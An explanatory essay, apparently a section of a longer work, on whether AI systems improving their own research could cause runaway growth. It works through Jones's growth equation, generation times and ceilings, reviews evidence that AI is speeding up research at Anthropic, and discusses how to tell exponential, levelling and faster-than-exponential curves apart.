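AI systems can improve their successors by helping with research, even if the text they add to the web does little for later models. They can write the code for an experiment, run it and look for cheaper ways to train a model. This loop could replace an earlier one, in which greater output supported more people, and so more researchers, until richer families began to have fewer children.

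Each improvement gives an AI company more research labour, but it also makes the next improvement harder. Growth speeds up only if the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty.

### Jones's equation with machines as the researchers

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of ideas that can compare these two effects:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. It is unrelated to the λ in Nagy and colleagues' curve. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The exponent β has the same meaning as in Bloom and colleagues' work on chips. The higher it is, the more quickly further percentage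 gains become harder to achieve.

Ord shows what changes when AI systems do the research. Suppose they do all of it, each as well as a person, and let A stand for how efficiently they use computing power. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so

L = CA

where C is the computing power devoted to research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the basic growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is runaway if λ is larger than β. The table shows how the result changes with λ and β. It includes the β of 0.2 implied for chips by Bloom and colleagues' figures, and their value of 3.4 for the US economy, though neither describes AI software.

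| λ | β | r | Growth rate after efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 (chips) | 1.8 | 74% higher |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 41% higher |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 29% lower |
| 1 | 3.4 (US economy) | −1.4 | 81% lower |

There are only rough estimates for AI software. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the ratio λ/β, which must be above 1 for runaway growth, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. That slightly favours an explosion, but the range also includes values below 1, so the loop could die out.

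Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", because the number of researchers keeps growing while their quality stays the same. A company could also use its AI systems to make cleverer ones, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

The equation also shows how a loop can greatly speed up progress without running away. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is only 0.5. If people do the research and their number grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows about half as fast as the workforce. If AI systems do it and computing power grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows as fast as computing power. Sales of AI computing capacity have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which no human workforce could match. Switching from people to machines would therefore greatly raise the growth rate, but only once, and the new rate would last only as long as computing power kept growing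 at that pace.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the basic growth equation, any r above 1 leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this depends on raising A to a power. Another equation behaves differently:

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is runaway. But the rate doubles only when A is squared. A takes the same time to grow from 10 to 100, from 100 to 10,000, and from 10,000 to 100 million. It eventually passes any given number, but it does not become infinite on any date.

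Growth could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the research community grew. Kurzweil preferred this form to one with a power above 1, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks this case is plausible but narrow, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily make growth slower than the equation predicts.

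Growth without a singularity becomes much more likely once a model includes the time each improvement takes.

### Generation time

In a continuous equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. The time for one trip around this loop, called the generation time, might fall much further for AI research than for human population. Ord's main result is that a singularity depends on how far and how fast the generation time falls.

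Suppose each trip around the loop takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over the first five years, and it remains finite after any number of years. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², also starting from 1, A reaches infinity at the end of the first year.

A singularity therefore requires infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time. Shorter and shorter trips don't guarantee this. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, although it takes 12,367 trips to pass ten years. If each trip instead takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years.

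Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the trips around the loop take a finite total time and A grows without bound over them. The gain from each trip can be small, and adding 1 to A each time would be enough. But if the trips shorten too slowly for their total time to be finite, no singularity occurs, however large the gains are.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the research that makes this happen. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes half a year, the fourth three months, and the total is

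2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. But factories take time to produce a new generation of chips, so suppose no doubling can take less than three months.

| Doubling | Time it takes with no minimum | Finished after | Time it takes with a three-month minimum | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 1 year | 3 years |
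| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 5th | 46 days | 3.88 years | 3 months | 4 years |
| 6th | 23 days | 3.94 years | 3 months | 4.25 years |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 years | 3 months | 5.25 years |

With the three-month minimum, growth settles at 16-fold a year and there is no singularity. But the two versions are identical for the first three years and nine months, so nobody could tell from speeds alone during that time whether a singularity was coming. They would also have to know how long it takes to build a chip. If the minimum were a year, growth would stop accelerating after the first doubling.

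Ord thinks some kind of minimum is very likely. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably run out of improvements if the slow ones made no progress.

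Generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes, differs from doubling time. In the example that goes from 1 to 2, 6 and 42, doublings get quicker even though each trip takes a year. A shrinking doubling time is good evidence of runaway growth, but it doesn't show that a singularity is coming. Ord gives the case of an AI measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity. He suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

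### How an explosion might unfold

If AI research takes off, Ord expects its growth to pass through four stages. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate itself rises, so growth is runaway. When generation times can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Eventually there is little left to improve, and progress levels off as in any S-curve.

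The fast exponential assumes that each trip around the loop multiplies A by the same factor. If each trip added the same amount instead, growth would settle into a steep straight line. The ceiling could also be well below the limits of intelligence. It might come from silicon chips, neural networks or a lack of training data, and a different technology might have a higher ceiling.

Ord doesn't give dates for these phases, and he doesn't think the lack of a singularity would make the process safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, developers would make a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

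### How much AI already helps

Infobae reported in October 2026, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

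These numbers measure how much work AI does, not how much faster it is improving. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI can't speed up the other half. Even instant coding would then only double the pace of research. Adding processor cores to a computer has the same limit, because they can't speed up the parts of a program that must run in sequence. When code takes less time to write, people also write more of it to test ideas they would once have skipped. One suggestion in the discussion of an essay by Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, is that good ideas may turn up about as often as before, while people test more of them in code.

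The best evidence on progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

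Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimates, which are based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

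METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. But METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions, which differed from what the company had been telling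 the public.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. In August Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was considerable but less than twofold. Its private report put the central estimate just below two and said that more than two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

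On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. Both statements can be true, since one is about a particular model and the other is about where research is heading. But the announcement to investors is partly a forecast, so it can't count as a second measurement alongside METR's.

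### A faster rate or a rising one?

A doubled pace could be a one-time speed-up, after which progress stays twice as fast, or one point in a continuing rise. METR's main comparison can't distinguish between the two. If the old pace was 1, the past year's average would be 2 whether the pace jumped to 2 at the start of the year and stayed there or climbed steadily from 1 to 3.

The meaning of a rising line also depends on its scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. A chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, measured by the odds of winning, so the programs' strength has grown exponentially. If Anthropic's index works in a similar way, a line that becomes twice as steep and then stays straight would mean faster exponential growth, and only a line that keeps getting steeper would mean runaway growth.

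There is some evidence that the pace of AI progress is still increasing. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when its Mythos model appeared, with no other change in pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation less plausible. Including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, as one would expect if the pace were still increasing, but both figures fall well within METR's margin of error.

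Cotra argues that even if AI progress held steady at double its previous pace, AI's help would still be growing. Capability depends on training compute and software, and only software progress has sped up. If compute normally accounts for a third to a half of progress, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the speed of software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She therefore starts from a four- to ninefold increase in effective labour.

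Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes a larger increase in labour every month. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the researchers' labour by about ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff report informally. This is a good reason to think the loop is working, because Anthropic can't hire fast enough to supply that much extra labour. It doesn't show that r is above 1, because a loop that only just makes up for harder problems would also need more and more labour to keep a constant pace.

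The forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That puts the company five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI takeoff that some of them wrote. All of them now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI researcher so good that a company would rather keep it than its entire human research staff. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

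Such a forecast needs continued acceleration, which is plausible, but the measurements don't yet establish it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a study of self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations may not lead to sustained acceleration, because a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner. Ord similarly thinks a measured r above 1 would be only limited evidence for an explosion, since the relationship could change at higher levels of A. The evidence so far supports a large speed-up at one company, probably due mostly to AI.

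### What could hold the loop back

Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck. An AI researcher can propose a hundred new training methods in a day, but finding out which of them work requires experiments. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power and a company has no more to spare, adding researchers achieves nothing. In Jones's equation, λ would then fall to zero, which would make runaway growth impossible.

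Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence already rules out the strongest version of this argument, because Anthropic doubled its pace through extra labour without running out of computing power. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later. Some new methods may also work only in very large models, which would make them expensive to discover and test. Davidson now considers an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely than he did, but far from inevitable.

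His first point assumes that labour did most of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different thing. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

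software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If computing power for experiments grew as fast as AI-assisted labour, labour would account for only 55% of their combined effect. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half of the speed-up.

If Anthropic needed more computing power to double its pace, the doubling is weaker evidence about whether labour alone could keep the loop going. In Greenblatt's model, 0.55 replaces λ when computing power is fixed, so growth is runaway only if β is below 0.55. A company can get around this by buying more chips, but then the loop depends on investors and chip factories and can't outpace them for long.

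*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a serious reply to the sceptics, because METR saw internal data that they have not seen. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a year is short compared with the time it takes to build chip factories and power stations.

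Another possible limit is that AI improves most easily at tasks a computer can check. Developers train models by rewarding them for correct answers, which works well for mathematics and programming but less well for judging whether a research question is worth pursuing. Ord thinks progress may stall on tasks that can't be checked this way, even if computing power becomes unlimited. METR's estimate can't show whether progress is stalling on those tasks, because it covers well-specified ones.

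Results may be easier to check in AI research than in most fields. If a training method is supposed to save computing power, a benchmark can often show overnight whether it does. Judging how well a system chooses what to try is harder, but if experiments take little computing power, AI systems can make up for poor judgement by running more of them. As models improve, though, telling a real advance from a lucky result may take longer tests that use more computing power. Computing power would then be the bottleneck again, and better judgement about which experiments to run would help more than additional researchers.

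## Telling exponential, faster and levelling curves apart

METR's figures can't show whether AI progress has settled at a faster pace or is still speeding up, and there are similar doubts about world output and the price of computation. Exponential, runaway and levelling growth look alike for a long time, even when the measurements are good.

### Three curves with the same start

Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and at first grow 10% a year, with continuous compounding. The first grows exponentially, the second follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, and the third follows a hyperbola with r = 1.1 that reaches infinity in year 100.

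| Curve | Year 10 | Year 30 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 100 | 2.70 | 17.3 | 61 |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 20.1 | 148 |
| Hyperbola, r = 1.1 | 2.87 | 35.4 | 1,024 |

If each measurement could be 20% too high or too low, a measurement of the exponential in year 10 could fall anywhere from 2.2 to 3.3, and both other curves lie well inside that range. In year 30 the range is 16 to 24, which still includes the logistic curve but not the hyperbola. All three curves are clearly separate by year 50, when the logistic curve has passed half its ceiling.

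Real data are harder to interpret than this, because nobody knows the starting growth rate in advance. An exponential that starts at 0.91 and grows 11.8% a year stays within 12% of the hyperbola for the first 30 years, and one that grows 9.6% a year stays within 5% of the logistic curve. Both gaps are smaller than the measurement error.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. If every measurement is 20% too high, the whole line moves up on a logarithmic axis and keeps its shape, so the growth rate comes out right. Random errors partly cancel when there are many measurements. Errors that change over time do the most damage, because they bend the line. Ancient population estimates may have this problem.

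### Growth rate against size

The most direct test is to plot the percentage growth rate against the size of the quantity. Exponential growth gives a flat line, logistic growth gives a line that falls to zero at the ceiling, and runaway growth gives a line that rises. If both axes are logarithmic, hyperbolic growth gives a straight line with slope r − 1.

This test needs long gaps between measurements. When readings are typically 20% off, a growth rate calculated from two readings a year apart is typically off by about 26 percentage points. With ten years between the readings, the error shrinks to about 2.6 points. Between years 20 and 30, the example logistic curve grows by an average of 8.9% a year, the exponential by 10% and the hyperbola by 13.4%. An error of 2.6 points is just small enough to distinguish the hyperbola from the exponential, but too large to distinguish the logistic curve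 from it.

Measurement errors also tilt the plot, so steady growth can look as if it is levelling off. If one reading is too low, the quantity looks small and its growth over the next period looks fast. A reading that is too high makes the quantity look large and its growth look slow.

Even a clear rise doesn't show that the greater size caused it.

### Paying for extra constants

Another approach is to fit several curves and see which comes closest to the data. A hyperbola has one more adjustable constant than an exponential and includes the exponential as a special case, so its best fit can never be worse. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each constant. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points per constant to a measure of how badly the curve fits, and the curve with the lowest score is preferred. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead adds the natural logarithm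 of the number of data points for each constant, which is 3.4 for 31 yearly readings.

With readings from year 0 to year 30 that are typically 20% off, selecting by BIC would correctly pick the logistic curve over an exponential only about one time in ten, and the hyperbola about four times in ten. An exponential may therefore be selected only because the data are too few or too rough to justify a more complicated curve.

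A penalty also can't make up for missing data. Even with BIC, Nagy and colleagues couldn't rank their three faster-than-exponential curves.

### Predicting data the curve hasn't seen

A stricter test is to fit each curve to the early data and see how well it predicts the later data. Extra constants help on this test only if they describe a pattern that continues into the later data.

The example curves are easy to tell apart this way. An exponential fitted to the first 30 years of the logistic curve predicts 122 for year 50, twice the true value of 61. One fitted to the first 30 years of the hyperbola predicts about 340, a third of the true value. Errors this large stand out even when the measurements are 20% off. Roodman's model failed a test of this kind when it repeatedly underestimated growth in the nineteenth century.

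The drawback is the twenty-year wait. A curve can also pass for a while after it has stopped being right, as von Foerster's did.

A quicker check is to drop a few data points and fit the curves again. If a different curve then fits best, the result depended on those points. But this check can't reveal an error that affects all the data, such as a poor choice of what to measure.

### Why an early S-curve hides its ceiling

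A logistic curve's growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 2% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 2% lower than at the start, too small a difference for ordinary measurements to detect. The table compares curves with the same starting conditions but different ceilings.

| Ceiling | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.8 | 15.2 | 39 |
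| 100 | 7.1 | 17.3 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 19.8 | 130 |
| None | 7.4 | 20.1 | 148 |

Data can show where a curve will level off only once it is well on its way to that ceiling. In year 20, a curve that will level off at 50 is only 8% below one that will grow without limit. In year 30, a measurement of 17.3 that could be 20% off is consistent with any ceiling above about 40, or with no ceiling.

### METR's time horizon

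The best-known growth curve for AI itself comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it would complete in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs, which is usually several times longer than the AI takes. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

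METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the results in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models released | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling times get shorter down each column, which is what runaway growth would produce. A single change of pace around 2024 would produce it too, because each period in the table includes the ones below it. The choice of tasks also matters. The new ones shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, mainly by lowering the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raising the one for GPT-5. (For models from before 2023, METR reused the old estimates, so the top row hardly tests the new tasks.)

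METR had also compared curves for models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected a logistic curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Later data could have settled whether growth was faster than exponential, but the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those; the other 26 times were estimates. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Measurements were least accurate for the newest models, which are the most useful for determining the shape of the curve.

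In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the trend. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, while the previous best model, released only two and a half months earlier, had scored about five. Cotra (2026) then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too low. That may well be right, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one result is consistent with both almost no progress and a huge jump.

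The doubling time is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts where people failed. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. This error shifts every horizon by the same factor, so it has little effect on the doubling time. An untested possibility is that the people who timed the harder tasks were also more skilled, which would make those tasks look too short and distort the doubling time.

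Data that show a steady doubling time can still fit curves that later diverge. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's data and finds that they all fit equally well. The curves give different dates for when a model will have a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 125 years. The 95% range is mid-2031 to late 2033 if growth stays exponential, and mid-2028 to early 2032 on one of the accelerating curves. Because these ranges overlap, reaching that point in late 2031 wouldn't show which curve was right.

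In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

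The level of the curve depends heavily on the kind of work. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

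A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that this one is widening. The internal figures cover only a few months, so they are weak evidence about the shape of the curve. Still, they are a reason not to assume that performance on messy work is improving as fast as performance on benchmark tasks.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied several of these tests together. The study, published in April, used four measures of AI progress:

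- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code with five attempts and no outside tools

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola with a singularity, with several kinds of gradual acceleration in between. Two allowed for a sudden change. One could bend at a date chosen from the data, and the other used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for older models that don't.

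Epoch AI compared the curves by fitting each one to the early data and measuring its error in predicting the later models. It then added one data point, refitted the curves and repeated this up to the present. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Finally, it dropped single points, or blocks containing a tenth of the data, to see whether a different curve would perform best.

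Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, all except WeirdML. Across those three, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models.

This is good evidence that growth sped up, but growth at a faster steady pace is not runaway. It looks more like a jump between two of Hanson's growth modes. Epoch AI couldn't rule out continued acceleration, because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure. It concluded that it couldn't identify a precise growth law. Six months is also a short time to test curves that differ mainly in the long run.

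The winning curve benefited somewhat from hindsight, because it treated reasoning models as a separate group, which no forecast made before they existed could have done. Epoch AI also points out that the label "reasoning models" is imprecise. Within a few months, developers also began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and to use more computing power when running their models. Any of these changes could have raised the pace.

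The lack of acceleration on WeirdML could mean that AI progress has sped up only on the kinds of task developers train for. The three measures that do show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

### No natural unit for capability

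AI progress seems explosive on the time-horizon chart but nearly linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that the two charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical scales, and that neither scale measures capability itself.

The choice of scale matters because a logarithm turns an exponential into a straight line and can turn faster-than-exponential growth into an ordinary exponential. An exponential stays exponential if minutes are changed to hours or every value is squared. Nobody can say whether capability is growing exponentially without knowing whether it corresponds to the time horizon or to its logarithm.

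We can ask whether warming is speeding up because a rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as one from 20°C to 30°C. Exam marks don't measure ability in equal steps like this. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

METR's horizon looks more solid, because minutes have a true zero and an hour is twice as long as half an hour. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 293 minutes, with Opus 4.6, which has one of 719. Taken literally, those figures make that single update a bigger advance than the whole history of AI before it, and few people would describe it that way. Counted in doublings, the update was an advance of 1.3, compared with about six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. The wide error in the Opus 4.6 figure does make this an extreme case.

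Lewis suggests that the horizon's exponential growth may come from how long tasks take people rather than from AI. The time a person needs seems to rise exponentially as tasks get harder. If so, the horizon will grow exponentially when the difficulty of the tasks models can manage rises steadily. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen roughly linearly since 2024, and each additional 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

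Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found a related problem within the scale in their statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the difficulty for AI hardly rises with length, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend in the horizon. But the best models' horizons passed through this easier range between early 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration around 2024 could come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in AI.

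The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human times but needs an assumption of its own. It relates each model's capability C to each benchmark's difficulty D with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a standard S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When α is 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes come from the choice of σ, and other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well. The estimate by METR that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace depends on this scale too.

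Lewis also questions the acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models and tested skills those models were good at. They also separated strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks did, which could make steady progress look faster. METR's suite may have a similar discontinuity where very short tasks give way to longer ones. Lewis calls this case far from conclusive, since progress might really have sped up. But if he is right, the same distortion could affect all three of Epoch AI's accelerating measures, so their agreement might not confirm the acceleration.

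Some findings don't depend on the scale. People can say which of two models is better, or when a model first passed a test they had chosen beforehand. Cotra's forecast in hours can also be right or wrong regardless of how hours relate to capability.

Counts of people, chips or bytes avoid the problem, because two chips are twice as many as one. The exponent r has a definite meaning for these counts, so it makes sense to ask whether their growth is runaway. World output and computing capacity are less clear-cut, because someone has to decide how much a better product or a faster chip is worth. Lewis thinks economic measures are still the least bad summary of AI, because people care directly about money and jobs.

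### A ceiling for AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, reach a much firmer conclusion than Epoch AI. They forecast that growth in the current wave of AI peaks around 2024 and that the wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. They therefore consider a singularity unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Their main data are the total number of well-known AI systems in each year from 1950 to 2023. They fit this with a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research:

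| Wave | Systems it eventually adds | Year of fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024 |

This is a count of AI systems, so it has a natural unit, but it doesn't measure how capable the systems are. If developers released fewer but far better systems, the curve would level off even as AI progress sped up.

The ceiling for the third wave is also uncertain. The data end in 2023, when the wave had reached about 42% of its supposed ceiling and was still short of its estimated midpoint. Some slowing could already show by then, but a list of well-known systems is likely to be least complete for the most recent years, and the missing systems would look like slowing too.

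Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from the two working together. The third-wave ceilings of these curves add up to about 1,190, well short of the overall ceiling of 1,665. The separate curves grow fastest in 2017, 2021 and 2022, so their combined growth should have peaked by late 2022, not in 2024. Systems that belong to none of the three groups could explain part of the mismatch, but they would have to be numerous and recent.

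The comparison with other curves doesn't make the forecast reliable. The three logistic curves fit the whole period since 1950 much better than a single exponential does, but that is little evidence on whether growth since 2010 has been exponential. The next best fit is a log-periodic power law, a wavy curve that speeds up towards a critical date. For the total number of systems, the AIC scores are 168.55 for the logistic curves and 168.88 for the power law, a negligible difference when each extra constant adds 2 points. The logistic curves fit the separate groups better, by a wide margin for universities, but for the total, a curve that levels off and one that heads for a critical date fit equally well.

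Jin and colleagues use the term cross-validation for a fit to a second set of data, the number of AI papers posted online from 2008 to 2023. This fit gives a similar midpoint, but researchers publish papers about the systems they build, so the two counts would probably rise together whatever came next. A real test would have been to fit the curves to the data up to about 2015 and then use them to predict the data from then to 2023.

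The fit to the AI papers can already be tested this way, because it implies that the number of new papers peaked at about 31,500 a year around the end of 2024 and has been falling since.
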